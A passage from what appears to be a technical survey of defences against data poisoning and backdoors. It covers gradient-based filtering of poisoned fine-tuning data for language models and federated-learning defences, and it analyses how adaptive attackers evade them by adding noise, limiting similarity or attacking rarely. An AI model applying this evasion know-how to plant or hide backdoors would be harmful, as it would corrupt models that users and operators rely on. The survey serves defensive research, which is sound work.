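| CoQA | 100% | 31–34% | 100% | 100% |

CUBE found all the poison, but its F1 was only 40% because three quarters of the examples it flagged were clean. GraCeFul missed more than a tenth of the poison on WebQA and flagged almost no clean examples. The attack success rate was still zero in all 12 tests, presumably because the remaining poison made up less than 1.5% of the training data.

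On CoQA, GraCeFul took 40 minutes, compared with 114 for CUBE and 252 for training without a defence. Memory is a bigger obstacle than running time. At four bytes per number, the gradients of 5,000 examples take up about 41 gigabytes even after step 2.

Wu and colleagues justify the transform with research showing that models learn backdoors faster at low frequencies. But that research concerns how a model's outputs vary with its inputs, whereas GraCeFul measures frequency across the rows and columns of a weight matrix. The order of the columns is arbitrary. Reordering the features throughout the network would change which patterns count as low-frequency without changing the model's behaviour. The transform may therefore be useful mainly for compressing the gradient.

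### GradSentry and the length of the answer

A more recent method, which Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *GradSentry*, introduce, also reads the true output layer but gives each example its own score instead of clustering. It takes the 16 largest singular values of the gradient, which measure the size of the separate patterns that make up the matrix, and scales them to sum to one. The score is their normalised entropy:

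$$H = -\frac{1}{\log 16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} q_j \log q_j$$

Here $q_j$ is the share of the $j$-th singular value. The score is 0 if one pattern makes up the whole gradient and 1 if all 16 patterns are equally large. The threshold lies in the gap between the low scores and the high ones, or at 0.7 if there is no clear gap.

GradSentry found every poisoned example in all 16 tests, which combined four datasets with four attacks, and reduced attack success to zero. It took 20 to 50 milliseconds per example, and about half as long as GraCeFul on WebQA. Its F1 on WebQA was only 70–73%, because over 40% of the examples it flagged were clean. The resulting model was about as accurate as one trained without a defence.

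Zhao and colleagues argue that poisoned examples have higher entropy because they have to teach the model both the normal task and the attack. Answer length may be a simpler explanation. Each token of the answer contributes one outer product to $G$, so $G$ has at most $m$ non-zero singular values for an answer of $m$ tokens, provided that the loss covers only the answer. The score therefore can't exceed $\log m / \log 16$, which is 0.25 for two tokens and 0.65 for six. An answer needs at least seven tokens to pass the threshold of 0.7.

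The attacker's phrase adds at least seven tokens to every poisoned answer, while the correct answer to a trivia question is often just a name. GradSentry may therefore be measuring length to a large extent. A test in which clean and poisoned answers were equally long would settle the question. (In an image classifier, each example's gradient is a single outer product, so the score would always be zero.)

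The evidence for GraCeFul is limited because the attacks used to test it have different triggers but all add the same words to the answer. A backdoor that replaced one name with another would affect far fewer token rows.

### ProtegoFed: clients that check their own data

Federated fine-tuning makes filtering harder because each client has few examples to compare. *ProtegoFed* (Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) considers honest companies that have unknowingly collected poisoned examples from their users. Rejecting suspicious clients helps little when all of them hold some poisoned data. With 25 clients and 10% of each client's data poisoned, the client-filtering defense Krum left attack success above 90% in 12 of 16 tests.

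ProtegoFed doesn't read the output layer. It reads part of an adapter in the last transformer layer, the final large block before the output layer. The adapter adds a product of two small matrices, $BA$, to a frozen weight matrix, and ProtegoFed uses the gradient of $B$, which has only 16,384 entries. Before training starts, the clients and the server do the following:

1. Each client computes this gradient for every example, applies a cosine transform, reduces the result to two dimensions and clusters the examples. If the clusters aren't distinct enough, it treats all its data as clean.
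2. Each client sends the server the average transformed gradient of its largest cluster.
3. The server clusters these averages and sends back the average of the largest group.
4. Each client adds this global average to its own data as an extra point, clusters again, and keeps only the examples in the same cluster as that point.

The transform does not help separate poisoned examples from clean ones here. As published, ProtegoFed keeps all the frequencies, and the full transform preserves every distance and angle between examples, so any clusters must already exist in the original gradients.

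ProtegoFed found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples in the 16 tests, and attack success was zero in all of them. When each client ran GraCeFul alone, it found 68% to 100%, with an F1 as low as 32%. ProtegoFed's checks took 13 seconds, about 1% of the training time, and removing the poisoned examples saved more time than the checks took. On entirely clean data, the checks reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point.

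Sharing the averages helps most when some clients hold mainly poisoned data. In one test, 40% of the clients had 10% of their data poisoned. The other clients had 70% poisoned, half of them by one attack and half by another. The clients found 11% of the poison without the global average and 99% with it. The mostly clean clients formed the largest group because the two attacks produced different gradients. If a single attack had hit all the other clients, they would have outnumbered the mostly clean ones. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when most of the data at every client is poisoned.

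They also compared several places to read the gradient, using WebQA:

| Gradient | Numbers per example | TPR | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last transformer layer, $B$ | 16,384 | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Last transformer layer, $A$ | 16,384 | 36.9% | 13.8% |
| Middle transformer layer, $B$ | 16,384 | 82.2% | 58.2% |
| First transformer layer, $B$ | 16,384 | 28.0% | 15.1% |
| Input layer | 131 million | 53.9% | 27.3% |
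| Output layer | 131 million | 76.3% | 59.1% |

The result for $A$ is poor because the gradient of $A$ contains $B$ as a factor, and $B$ is zero before training, so the gradient is zero for every example. Zhao and colleagues instead attribute the poor result to $A$'s random initial values.

The output layer may carry the signal despite its lower score. When Wu and colleagues had all the data in one place, using the gradient of either the output layer or $B$ in the last transformer layer reduced attack success to zero, while using $B$ in the first layer left it at 60% to 99%. In the federated test, each client had fewer than 200 examples, and most of the 32,000 token rows had nothing to do with the attack. Zhao and colleagues also had to compress the output layer's gradient differently because of its size. For a client with little data, a small matrix near the end of the network seems more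 practical than the output layer.

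## Whether the signal survives when honest clients hold different data

When honest clients hold different data, a server has to decide whether an unusual update comes from false labels or just from an unusual mix of examples. Differences between honest clients' last-layer gradients should help a defence that looks for attackers who resemble one another, but hurt one that looks for departures from the majority.

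### Two clients with the same bias gradient

Suppose half of an honest client's examples are real 7s. Half of a malicious client's examples are 1s relabelled as 7s. The other half is the same for both clients, correctly labelled and spread evenly over the other nine digits. An untrained model gives every digit a probability of about 0.1. The bias gradient for a class is the average predicted probability minus the share of examples with that label, so for both clients it is

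$$0.1 - 0.5 = -0.4 \text{ for class 7}, \qquad 0.1 - 0.056 = 0.044 \text{ for every other class}$$

No method that reads only the biases can tell these clients apart. The weight rows can differ, because each example's error is multiplied by its features. While all the predictions are about 0.1, the weight gradient for class 7 is

$$0.1\,\bar h - 0.5\,\bar h_7$$

where $\bar h$ is the average of the features over all the client's examples and $\bar h_7$ is the average over those labelled 7. Let real 7s have the average features (3, 1), real 1s (1, 3), and the shared half of the data (2, 2). The honest client's row for class 7 is then (−1.25, −0.35) and the malicious client's is (−0.35, −1.25). The cosine similarity between the two rows is only 0.52, but both rows add up to −1.6. FedGrad's by-class gradient sums would therefore be identical too, and only the direction of the features separates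 the clients.

Even the full rows show only that the two clients label different pictures as 7. To tell which client is right, the server needs some real 7s of its own or enough honest clients who have them.

This ambiguity fades once the shared model recognises both digits. But skewed data keep the model inaccurate for longer, so honest clients continue to send large gradients that reflect their own mix of labels.

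### What skewed data do to each rule

For the majority rule, the damage is easy to calculate. In the earlier example with IID data, an attacker who relabelled all its dogs moved the entry for dogs by 0.1, more than ten times the standard deviation among honest clients. If each client instead draws its mix of ten classes from a Dirichlet distribution with the parameter $\alpha$ for every class, the standard deviation of one class's share is

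$$\sqrt{\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{10\alpha + 1}}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, this is 0.12. The same attacker is now less than one standard deviation from the average, and many honest clients are further from it.

The same scatter helps the similarity rule, but only if the attackers' gradients stay similar. Suppose two attackers relabel 1s as 7s and fill the rest of their data with correctly labelled examples of a single class, different for each attacker. Near the start of training, their bias gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.93 if 80% of their data are poisoned, 0.38 if half are, and −0.02 if 30% are. At 30%, they are barely more alike than two honest clients with different single classes, whose similarity is −0.11. Tabassum and Wu likewise attribute STAR-FL's weaker results on skewed data to malicious updates also becoming more diverse.

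When all honest clients hold similar data, the advantage passes to the majority rule, for the reasons given earlier.

The hardest case for both rules is probably a population made up of small groups, such as a few hospitals that treat the same rare disease. A similarity rule flags the members of such a group because they resemble one another, and a majority rule flags them because they differ from everyone else.

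### Five meanings of "non-IID"

Papers report success on "non-IID data" for populations that differ enormously. The scales in five of them work as follows:

- Fung and colleagues give each honest client some uniform data from all classes and fill the rest with a class of its own. With 0% uniform data, each client has one class.
- Nguyen and colleagues divide the clients into ten groups, one per class. A share $\varphi$ of each class goes to its own group, and the rest goes to random clients.
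- Tabassum and Wu use a Dirichlet distribution.
- Wang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *BoBa*, spread a share $1-p$ of the data evenly. They sort the remainder by label, cut it into 1,000 pieces and give each of 50 clients 20 pieces.
- Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honest Score Client Selection Scheme*, fill a share $p$ of each client's data with one or more favoured classes and the rest with the others.

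One way to compare the scales is to calculate how much a class's share varies between honest clients when there are ten classes. The figures below are rough and assume that BoBa's pieces are distributed at random and that each group in the Honest Score test favours two or three classes.

| Test | Setting | Standard deviation of one class's share |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples of 1,000 images | IID | 0.01 |
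| Wang and colleagues | $p = 0.4$ (default) | 0.03 |
| Wang and colleagues | $p = 1$ | 0.07 |
| Tabassum and Wu | $\alpha = 1.0$ | 0.09 |
| Tabassum and Wu | $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.12 |
| Li and colleagues | $p = 0.9$ | 0.15 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | $\varphi = 0.5$ (default) | 0.15 |
| Fung and colleagues | 50% uniform data | 0.15 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | $\varphi = 1$ | 0.30 |
| Fung and colleagues | 0% uniform data | 0.30 |

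BoBa's default is much closer to IID data than to any of the other settings. It corresponds to a Dirichlet parameter of about 12.

The standard deviation doesn't capture how many honest clients share a class. In FoolsGold's most skewed setting, each of the ten honest clients holds a different class, while FedGrad's most skewed setting has 20 clients for each class. If the server picks ten of FedGrad's 200 clients at random, about four pairs per round share a class on average, and each of those pairs could look like sybils.

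### How the last-layer defences did

Fung and colleagues used ten honest clients and five sybils, and set the share of uniform data separately for each group at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, which gave 25 combinations. To create a sybil, they built an honest client whose favoured class was 0 and relabelled all its 0s as 1s. The poisoned share of a sybil's data therefore ranged from about 10%, when all of its data was uniform, to 100%, when none was.

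Attack success stayed below 1% in every combination, for both digits and faces. The sybils were still recognisable when all the honest clients had the same mix of classes, because the poisoned rows stood out. These results are the best evidence that a shared goal can still be detected when honest clients hold different data. However, the sybils always had the same mix of classes as one another, and no two honest clients ever favoured the same class.

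FedGrad was similarly stable. Nguyen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 against an edge-case attack in which the attackers kept their models close to the shared one. However much the clients' data differed, the attack succeeded about 5% of the time, and main accuracy was almost the same as without a defence. They describe the false positive rate on IID data as "acceptable" but give no figures for it.

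In most of FedGrad's tests, the attackers drew their clean data from a single distribution while the honest clients' data differed, which made the attackers easier to recognise. Nguyen and colleagues argue that this is realistic, since an attacker can copy one good dataset to all its clients. In a test on EMNIST where the attackers' data also differed, attack success was again about 5% and main accuracy was 98.8%. So FedGrad doesn't seem to need the attackers to have similar data, at least on handwriting.

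STAR-FL's results are less stable. Tabassum and Wu tested it at two levels of skew:

| Malicious clients | $\alpha$ | Fashion-MNIST: main accuracy | Fashion-MNIST: attack success | CIFAR-10: main accuracy | CIFAR-10: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0 | 88.9% | 2.1% | 58.1% | 8.4% |
| 10% | 0.5 | 79.3% | 2.5% | 46.2% | 3.2% |
| 20% | 1.0 | 86.6% | 4.1% | 52.4% | 11.6% |
| 20% | 0.5 | 78.2% | 6.1% | 42.2% | 7.8% |
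| 30% | 1.0 | 88.2% | 9.1% | 56.3% | 10.6% |
| 30% | 0.5 | 79.2% | 20.1% | 42.7% | 13.0% |

With 30% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, attack success more than doubled as the data became more skewed. On CIFAR-10 with 10% or 20% malicious clients, attacks succeeded less often on the more skewed data. Tabassum and Wu conclude that skew reduces accuracy and makes attacks more successful, but their table consistently supports only the claim about accuracy.

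The low accuracy makes the CIFAR-10 figures hard to interpret. A model that is right only 43% of the time may classify a dog as a horse without any trigger, or fail to learn the backdoor for the same reason it fails to learn the classes. With IID data and 30% attackers, STAR-FL reached 72.6%. The table has no results for plain averaging, so it doesn't show how much of the drop in accuracy comes from the skew and how much from the defence. That comparison is available for CIFAR-100 with $\alpha = 0.7$, where STAR-FL reached 53.6% and plain averaging 59.3%.

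STAR-FL also changes its procedure for skewed data. It chooses the number of clusters from the data instead of always using two, and it no longer removes updates that lie far from the centre of their cluster. The server therefore has to know in advance roughly how much its clients' data differ.

Using only the biases gave mixed results. Wilkerson and colleagues plotted each client's smallest and largest bias change. On IID CIFAR-10, attackers were separate from honest clients over 50 runs. On handwriting from 3,383 people, the two groups could overlap, as the example of the two clients with half their data labelled 7 would suggest. The method still stopped the attack and reached 94.2% accuracy when 10% of clients were attackers, but it failed at 30%.

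A defense can also keep attack success low on skewed data while wrongly excluding many honest clients. In the FedSurrogate comparison described earlier, FedGrad stopped two of the three attacks but flagged more than half of the honest clients.

### When the attackers are one group among several

Li and colleagues tested majority rules on the kind of grouped population described above. Twenty clients formed four groups of five, and each group favoured different digits from MNIST. All five clients in one group were malicious and relabelled 5s as 8s.

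The defences were Krum, the coordinate-wise median, the trimmed mean and FLTrust, which gives more weight to clients whose updates more closely match an update the server computes from its own clean data. With IID data, overall accuracy stayed at 84–85% under all four defences, and the model classified 53–60% of 5s correctly, about as many as without an attack. With $p = 0.9$, accuracy fell to 65–72% and the model classified almost no 5s correctly.

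The results for 9s, which had no part in the attack, are just as bad. With Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, the classifier recognised none of the 9s. Presumably these rules discarded or outvoted the honest clients who held most of them. With FLTrust, the classifier recognised 77% of 9s, but the five attackers still had a combined weight of 10% at the end of training.

No run used the same skewed data without attackers, so it's unclear how much of the damage the attack caused. These rules also compare whole updates, not just the last layer. Li and colleagues tested whether the gradients could be separated by reducing them to three dimensions with PCA, using clothing images and attackers who relabelled two classes. On IID data, the attackers' gradients were clearly separate from those of the honest clients. With $p = 0.9$, the honest clients' gradients were so far from one another that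 the attackers' gradients no longer stood out.

Jebreel and Domingo-Ferrer, by contrast, could still separate label flippers from honest clients on non-IID CIFAR-10 by comparing clients' lists of last-layer similarities. Their data were less skewed ($\alpha = 1$, or about 0.09 on the common scale, compared with 0.15), and they left the other layers out of the comparison. Either difference could explain the disagreement.

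### Estimating the label mix first

If different label mixes make honest clients look suspicious, a server could estimate each client's mix and take it into account. DeepSight, which Rieger, Nguyen and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this by measuring how varied a client's labels are. For each class $k$, the server adds up the absolute changes in the last layer's bias and weights to get an "update energy":

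$$E_k = |\Delta b_k| + \sum_j |\Delta W_{k,j}|$$

DeepSight squares these energies and divides each square by the total of the squares. Suppose there are ten classes, the model is untrained, and an honest client has data from only one class. The errors are −0.9 for that class and 0.1 for each of the others, so after one gradient step that class has 90% of the total squared energy and each of the others has about 1%. The server counts the classes whose share isn't negligible compared with the largest. DeepSight treats a client as suspicious if it has far fewer such classes than other clients, on the theory that an attacker needs to concentrate its data on the attack.

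By that count alone, the single-class client would look like an attacker. DeepSight therefore groups clients that seem to have similar training data, using the energies, the last layer's biases and the predictions of each client's model on random inputs. It then decides whether to reject a client based on how many members of its group are suspicious. This protects an unusual client in a group with varied data, but not a group made up entirely of honest clients whose data covers few classes.

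Results for DeepSight vary. Nguyen and colleagues cite a reported attack success rate of 7.1% and accuracy of 80.5% against an edge-case backdoor on CIFAR-10, but they couldn't run DeepSight themselves because its code wasn't public. In the *BackFed* results described earlier, DeepSight missed almost half of the malicious updates in an edge-case attack.

BoBa estimates which labels a client has, not just how many, and then compares clients that have the same ones:

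1. For each class, the server adds up the weight row of the client's last-layer gradient and reverses the sign. If the features are never negative, a large positive value means that the client has many examples with that label.
2. It marks each class whose value is above a threshold as one the client holds in quantity.
3. It forms one group per class from the clients who hold that class. A client can belong to several groups, and the server trims them so that the groups have similar sizes and each client belongs to about the same number.
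4. Within each group, every client "votes" for the half of the group whose updates are most similar to its own. (The server computes these votes, so clients can't fake them.)
5. The server adds up each client's votes from all its groups and turns the totals into weights with a softmax function.

This procedure could distinguish the two clients with identical biases. The malicious client's false 7s would put it in the group for class 7, alongside clients with real 7s. The server would then compare their updates, where the features of the relabelled 1s should look different. But this works only if most clients in the group have real 7s, so the method needs an honest majority for each class, not just overall.

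When Wang and colleagues compared the label estimates with the true data, every entry was correct on all three datasets, except at $p = 0.2$, where 89–96% were correct. Errors matter less at that setting because the clients are nearly alike. The derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but the test clients trained for five epochs with Adam, so the estimates seem to tolerate some departure from that assumption.

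The main tests used the true label matrix instead of the estimates, since the two agreed at the default skew. Five of 50 clients were malicious, and ten clients took part in each round. All attackers had the same poisoned examples but different clean data. These are the attack success rates on CIFAR-10, with the range of main accuracy in the last column:

| Defence | Poisoned data only | Disguised and scaled update | Split trigger | Identical copies | Main accuracy |
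|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 96.0% | 69.2% | 17.8% | 62.7% | 68–69% |
| Krum | 100.0% | 99.4% | 40.6% | 88.0% | 64–67% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 95.1% | 59.7% | 20.0% | 53.1% | 67–68% |
| CONTRA | 37.9% | 24.9% | 35.4% | 56.0% | 47–68% |
| BoBa | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 0.4% | 70–72% |

BoBa stopped every attack and had the highest accuracy, though the CIFAR-10 results don't support the attack success rate below 0.1% given in the paper's abstract. CONTRA's failure against identical copies is surprising, because copies should be the easiest case for a similarity rule to detect. Client sampling may be the reason. With five attackers among 50 clients and ten clients sampled per round, about three quarters of rounds include at most one attacker, so there is usually no pair of copies to compare.

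Wang and colleagues report that attack success stayed low at every level of skew they tried, but they did not test strongly specialised clients. The default skew was mild, and even the most extreme value of $p$ would leave clients more alike than STAR-FL's at $\alpha = 1.0$.

The softmax step could also leave such clients with very little weight, since a client with five fewer votes than another gets less than 1% of the other's weight in that round. BoBa uses the last layer only to estimate labels. By default, it compares whole updates to detect attackers, so its success doesn't show that the last layer is enough for both tasks.

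### Judging clients against clean data

A server with clean examples of every class doesn't have to infer what honest training looks like. The Honest Score scheme, which Li and colleagues designed against label flipping, ignores gradients and tests each client's model directly. The server measures the accuracy $A_{i,c}$ of client $i$'s model on each class $c$, and the accuracy $P_c$ of the shared model. The client's score is

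$$S_i = \sum_c A_{i,c}\,(1 - P_c)$$

so the classes that the shared model handles worst count the most. The server then averages only the clients with the highest scores.

In an example from the paper, the shared model's accuracy on three classes is 0.24, 0.55 and 0.57. One client's accuracy on them is 0.71, 0.82 and 0.65, and another's is 0.41, 0.80 and 0.97. Both clients average 0.73, but the first gets a score of 1.19 and the second 1.09, because the second does badly on the first class, which seems to be under attack.

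On the grouped MNIST data where the other four defences failed, this scheme reached 88.3% accuracy and correctly classified 66% of 5s and 88% of 9s. It also remained effective as the number of attackers grew. On Fashion-MNIST with $p = 0.8$ and 35% attackers, the model correctly classified 74.6% of the attacked class, compared with 23.9% for the next best defence.

An honest client with no images of the digit 5 might also do badly on 5s after local training, so a low score doesn't prove an attack. The scheme partly corrects for this by giving a class more weight when the shared model starts to fail at it, which moves clients who hold that class up the ranking. But the server has to know what share of clients are attackers and have clean data equal to 5% of the training set, or 3,000 images for MNIST.

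It would also be a poor defence against backdoors, since a model with a hidden trigger can be accurate on clean images of every class. In *Fisher Calibration for Backdoor-Robust Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, Huang, Ye and colleagues make this objection to defences that judge clients by their accuracy or loss on clean data. They also argue that rules for identifying malicious clients are unsuited to skewed data, because unusual honest clients and attackers both move away from the ideal model.

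Their alternative compares how much each parameter matters for a client's own data and for clean validation data. They measure this by averaging the squared gradient of the log-probability of the correct label over each dataset. During local training, clients limit changes to parameters for which the two averages differ greatly, and the server gives less weight to clients whose differences are large overall.

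Weighting clients avoids the need to classify each one as honest or malicious, but a hospital with rare cases would still receive less weight by design, because its data differ from the validation set. The server also relies on clients to calculate the values for their private data, and a malicious client could report false ones.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these tests separates the effect of false labels from the effect of an unusual label mix. A better test would pair each attacker with an honest client that has the same number of examples under each label. If an attacker has 500 relabelled 1s among its 7s, the honest client would have 500 real 7s in their place. A method that flags both clients at the same rate is responding to the label mix, not to the poison.

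Experimenters could save every update from one undefended training run and apply all the rules to the same updates, once using the last layer and once using the whole model. They should vary the overall skew and the number of honest clients in each group separately, since FoolsGold may work well when ten honest clients all hold different kinds of data but badly when they form five pairs with similar data. They should also vary how much clean data the attackers have in common.

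It would help to train a classifier on some of the saved updates, with the attackers labelled, and test it on attackers and twins from other runs. If it could distinguish them using only the last layer, the signal would have survived, and any failure of FoolsGold or FedGrad would come from the method's rule for rejecting clients. If it succeeded only with the whole model, that would support inspecting more layers. If it failed with both, a server would probably need clean data of its own.

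Each defence would then need full training runs with and without attackers to measure its effect on the model. The results should include the false positive rate for clients with rare classes and the accuracy on those classes, because overall accuracy can stay high even if the model fails to recognise a digit that only one client holds.

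## Whether the signal survives attackers who adapt

An adaptive attacker knows the defence and changes its data or updates to avoid it. Malicious clients have to send updates that differ from one another to get past a similarity rule such as FoolsGold, and updates that resemble those of honest clients to get past a majority rule. Either change weakens the attack or increases the resources it needs, so a defence can still be useful if a successful attack would need more resources than the attacker has.

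### The price of looking different

Suppose $k$ sybils send updates of length 1, and every two of them have a cosine similarity of $c$. The length of their sum limits how hard they can push the model in any one direction. Its square is the sum of $k$ squared lengths and $k(k-1)$ products between pairs, so the length is

$$\sqrt{k + k(k-1)\,c}$$

Ten identical updates of length 1 give a combined push of 10. If the similarity between each pair is 0.1, the push is at most 4.4, and if the updates are all perpendicular, it is 3.2. To get back to 10 at a similarity of 0.1, the attacker must either make each update 2.3 times as long, which a check on length might catch, or use 28 sybils instead of ten.

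Comparing gradients makes an attack harder but not impossible, because even sybils that send perpendicular gradients gain influence as their number grows. The comparison also constrains only the parameters that the server compares, so a last-layer check doesn't limit what attackers do in earlier layers.

Attackers who try to look like honest clients can also weaken their own attack. Yang and colleagues, who rank clients by the length of the last-layer gradient, tested attackers who trained their models both to carry a working backdoor and to stay close in direction to the shared model. When the two aims had equal weight, attack success on MNIST was only 32%, apparently without a defence, compared with 99.8% for the undisguised attack. With milder disguises, the defence kept attack success below 0.5%. But the attackers disguised the direction of the whole model, while the defence measures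 the length of the last-layer gradient, so they weren't trying to change the quantity used to detect them.

### FoolsGold's own tests

Fung and colleagues tried four strategies for an attacker who knows FoolsGold. The first was to mix poisoned examples with correctly labelled ones, or with examples for a second attack. The average attack success rate never exceeded 0.3%. The second was to change the batch size, since smaller batches make updates more random. This helped only slightly, and only on product reviews with one example per batch, where 4.8% of attacks succeeded.

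In the third strategy, two sybils added noise that made their updates look different but cancelled out in the server's sum, so the attack lost no strength. The noise made the updates longer, but FoolsGold ignores length. The sybils added it to the unimportant parameters that FoolsGold's weighting is meant to discount. The attack succeeded when the server compared all the parameters, but its success rate fell to nearly zero when the server compared only the most important ones, fewer than about 10% of the total. Comparing only 1% reduced the model's accuracy because honest clients also began to look alike. Weighting the parameters by importance worked about as well as the best cut-off.

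MNIST is a favourable case for this remedy because many of its pixels are always black. The last layer of a deep network receives learned features rather than pixels, and the noise test doesn't show how many of those features a server could safely ignore.

In the fourth strategy, the sybils monitored their own similarity and sent poison only while it was below a chosen limit. FoolsGold caught them if the limit was above 0.27. With a limit of 0.01, they could avoid detection, but the attacker needed at least 10 sybils for every honest client whose data opposed the attack. Under plain averaging, the sybils would only have to outnumber those clients. Fung and colleagues concede that an attacker with enough sybils and a low enough limit can defeat FoolsGold.

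These attacks did target the last-layer statistic, since the model had only one layer and the attackers computed the same similarity as the server. The figure of 10 is less certain because it comes from how often two sybils could send poison. If each can do so a tenth of the time, ten are needed to match one honest client. In a larger group, each sybil would have more possible matches and might have to hold back more often. But a better strategy might need fewer sybils. By the formula above, ten sybils with a similarity of 0.01 could push up to 3.3 times as hard as one client. How much it helps to make attackers use ten times as many sybils also depends on the system, because opening ten times as many free accounts is much easier than compromising ten times as many phones.

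### Did FedGrad and STAR-FL face adaptive attackers?

Nguyen and colleagues assume that attackers know how FedGrad's server works, but the attackers in their tests made little use of that knowledge. The most evasive ones kept their models close to the shared model. This tactic is better suited to fooling Krum, which compares distances between models, than FedGrad, whose scores are mostly cosines and so depend mainly on direction.

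Three further tests on EMNIST or a similar setup varied the attackers:

- **Unequal poisoning.** A quarter of the clients were malicious. Four fifths of these poisoned 15% of their data and the rest poisoned 50%. Attack success was about 5%, with an accuracy of 99.4%.
- **Different clean data.** Attack success was again about 5%, as described in the previous section.
- **A malicious majority.** With 70% attackers, attack success was about 10%, roughly what the model showed without any attack, and accuracy was about 98.5%.

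The first two tests matter because they make attackers less alike, but neither includes a result for an undefended model. Most attackers in the first test also poisoned less of their data than usual, which would have weakened the attack even without a defense.

In the third test, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied the soft filter's threshold by 0.35, which lowered its maximum from 0.5 to 0.175. A server's operator would have to know that most clients were malicious before making this change, because with an honest majority the same setting would flag even more honest clients than usual. The test suggests that the scores still separated many attackers from honest clients, but it doesn't show that FedGrad works against a malicious majority when the operator is unaware of it.

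Tabassum and Wu ran a test of STAR-FL that they call adaptive. The attackers added random noise to their updates, poisoned every round instead of every third one, and each used several triggers. With 30% of clients malicious, the attack success rate was 3.4% on Fashion-MNIST and 4.3% on CIFAR-10. The rates for the ordinary attack were 3.6% and 4.1%, so the changes made almost no difference.

Only one of the changes, poisoning every round, clearly targets a part of the defence. It makes a client's behaviour consistent, which should help the client pass the check against its own past. Random noise is a weak test of the similarity check, because the server first reduces the updates to the two directions in which they vary most, and this removes most of the noise. The attackers also did not adjust their updates to lower the similarity that the server measures, and Tabassum and Wu assume that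 attackers know nothing about the server's rule. The final step of STAR-FL, which reverses parameter changes that clients disagree about, may also have stopped attacks that the last-layer check missed.

### Attackers without a shared goal

The idea that attackers resemble one another fails when there is only one attacker, a case FoolsGold handles badly, and when several attackers have different goals. FoolsGold did stop five attacks at once, but each sybil shared its goal with four others.

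With one client per goal, the similarity can disappear. Suppose two attackers put a trigger on images from all the other classes and relabel them, one as class 1 and the other as class 2. If the model still recognises the images, the first attacker's average error is −1 for class 1 and +1/9 for each of the other nine classes. The second attacker's error has the −1 at class 2. The cosine similarity between them is

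$$\frac{-\tfrac{2}{9} + \tfrac{8}{81}}{1 + \tfrac{9}{81}} = -\tfrac{1}{9}$$

This equals the similarity calculated earlier for two honest clients who each hold a different single class. If the attackers instead relabel the same source class with different targets, they share one of their two affected rows, so their similarity is 0.5.

Researchers have only recently begun to study such attacks. Biswas and colleagues call a single shared trigger and target label "a standard assumption in this domain". *Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2024) drops this assumption and considers independent attackers who each have their own trigger and target class. In *Act in Collusion* (2024), one adversary controls several devices and uses them to plant different backdoors, so devices with the same controller may not share a target label.

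Splitting the goals can also make the attacks less effective. In *Infighting in the Dark*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that uncoordinated attackers with ordinary triggers interfere with each other, because their backdoors compete for the same parts of the network. They tested 100 clients, three of which were attackers with different targets. Without a defence, average attack success on CIFAR-10 was 32%, because usually one attacker succeeded and the other two failed.

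Two other attacks avoid this problem by optimising the trigger. A3FL makes the trigger robust to attempts to remove the backdoor, and Li and colleagues' Mirage makes triggered images look to the network like real members of the target class. The table shows the average success of the three attacks.

| Defence | Ordinary trigger | A3FL | Mirage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.9% | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| FoolsGold | 32.5% | 95.3% | 97.4% |
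| DeepSight | 31.7% | 96.6% | 97.4% |
| Multi-Krum | 1.6% | 78.2% | 92.3% |
| FLAME | 1.8% | 79.4% | 95.9% |

FoolsGold made almost no difference, but that may not be because the three attackers used different labels. Ten of the 100 clients took part in each round, so only about 3% of rounds contained more than one attacker. Unless the server compared clients across rounds, FoolsGold would have made just as little difference if the attackers had all used the same label.

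Multi-Krum and FLAME, which detect departures from the majority, stopped the ordinary triggers. This makes sense, since having different goals doesn't make any single attacker look more honest. Different goals could still cause problems for LFighter, which keeps only the two class rows that seem most affected and would miss attacks on other rows.

### Attackers who misbehave rarely

Many defences use clients' behaviour from earlier rounds, which reduces false alarms but can protect a client that attacks only occasionally. For example, if a client's soft-filter score in FedGrad averages 0.2 over 40 honest rounds and then reaches 1.0 in a malicious round, the client's average rises only to 0.22.

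FedGrad's trust score can also protect an attacker. A client that attacks every fourth round, and is flagged only in those rounds, would have a trust score of 0.81 and be pardoned each time. In practice, FedGrad's many false alarms make this less likely. Its two filters flag honest clients 43% of the time. If they flagged the attacker at the same rate in its honest rounds, its score would be only 0.57, too low for a pardon. More accurate filters, with fewer false alarms, would therefore make the attacker more likely to be pardoned.

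STAR-FL's check against past rounds has the opposite weakness, since it can catch an occasional attacker but miss one that poisons every round. ARGUS, the decentralised defence by Biswas and colleagues, uses history more safely. It judges every update on current evidence and uses past records only to reject more updates, so an update that the neighbours have confirmed as malicious is rejected even if its sender has a good record.

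Whether rare attacks are worthwhile depends on how long a backdoor lasts. *BackFed* measured how many rounds attack success stayed above 50% after the attackers stopped. On CIFAR-10 without a defence, a fixed trigger lasted 263 rounds and optimised triggers lasted essentially all 300 rounds of follow-up. An attacker with such a trigger could behave honestly in most rounds and still keep the backdoor working.

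### Many defences under one protocol

*BackFed* is the broadest independent comparison that includes last-layer defences. In its main tests, 10% of the clients were malicious, each with different data, and they attacked whenever the server happened to pick them. This setup is harder for FoolsGold than its original tests because, as in the BoBa tests, most rounds contained at most one attacker. The table shows average attack success on CIFAR-10 over the last 30 rounds of the attack. IBA is another attack that optimises its trigger.

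| Defence | Fixed trigger | Edge-case | A3FL | IBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 58.2% | 46.6% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| Norm clipping | 48.9% | 46.8% | 90.0% | 100.0% |
| FoolsGold | 86.5% | 14.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| DeepSight | 68.2% | 49.7% | 96.9% | 100.0% |
| FLAME | 84.2% | 58.0% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Multi-Krum | 12.2% | 35.4% | 60.5% | 100.0% |
| RLR | 11.3% | 2.8% | 64.5% | 60.8% |

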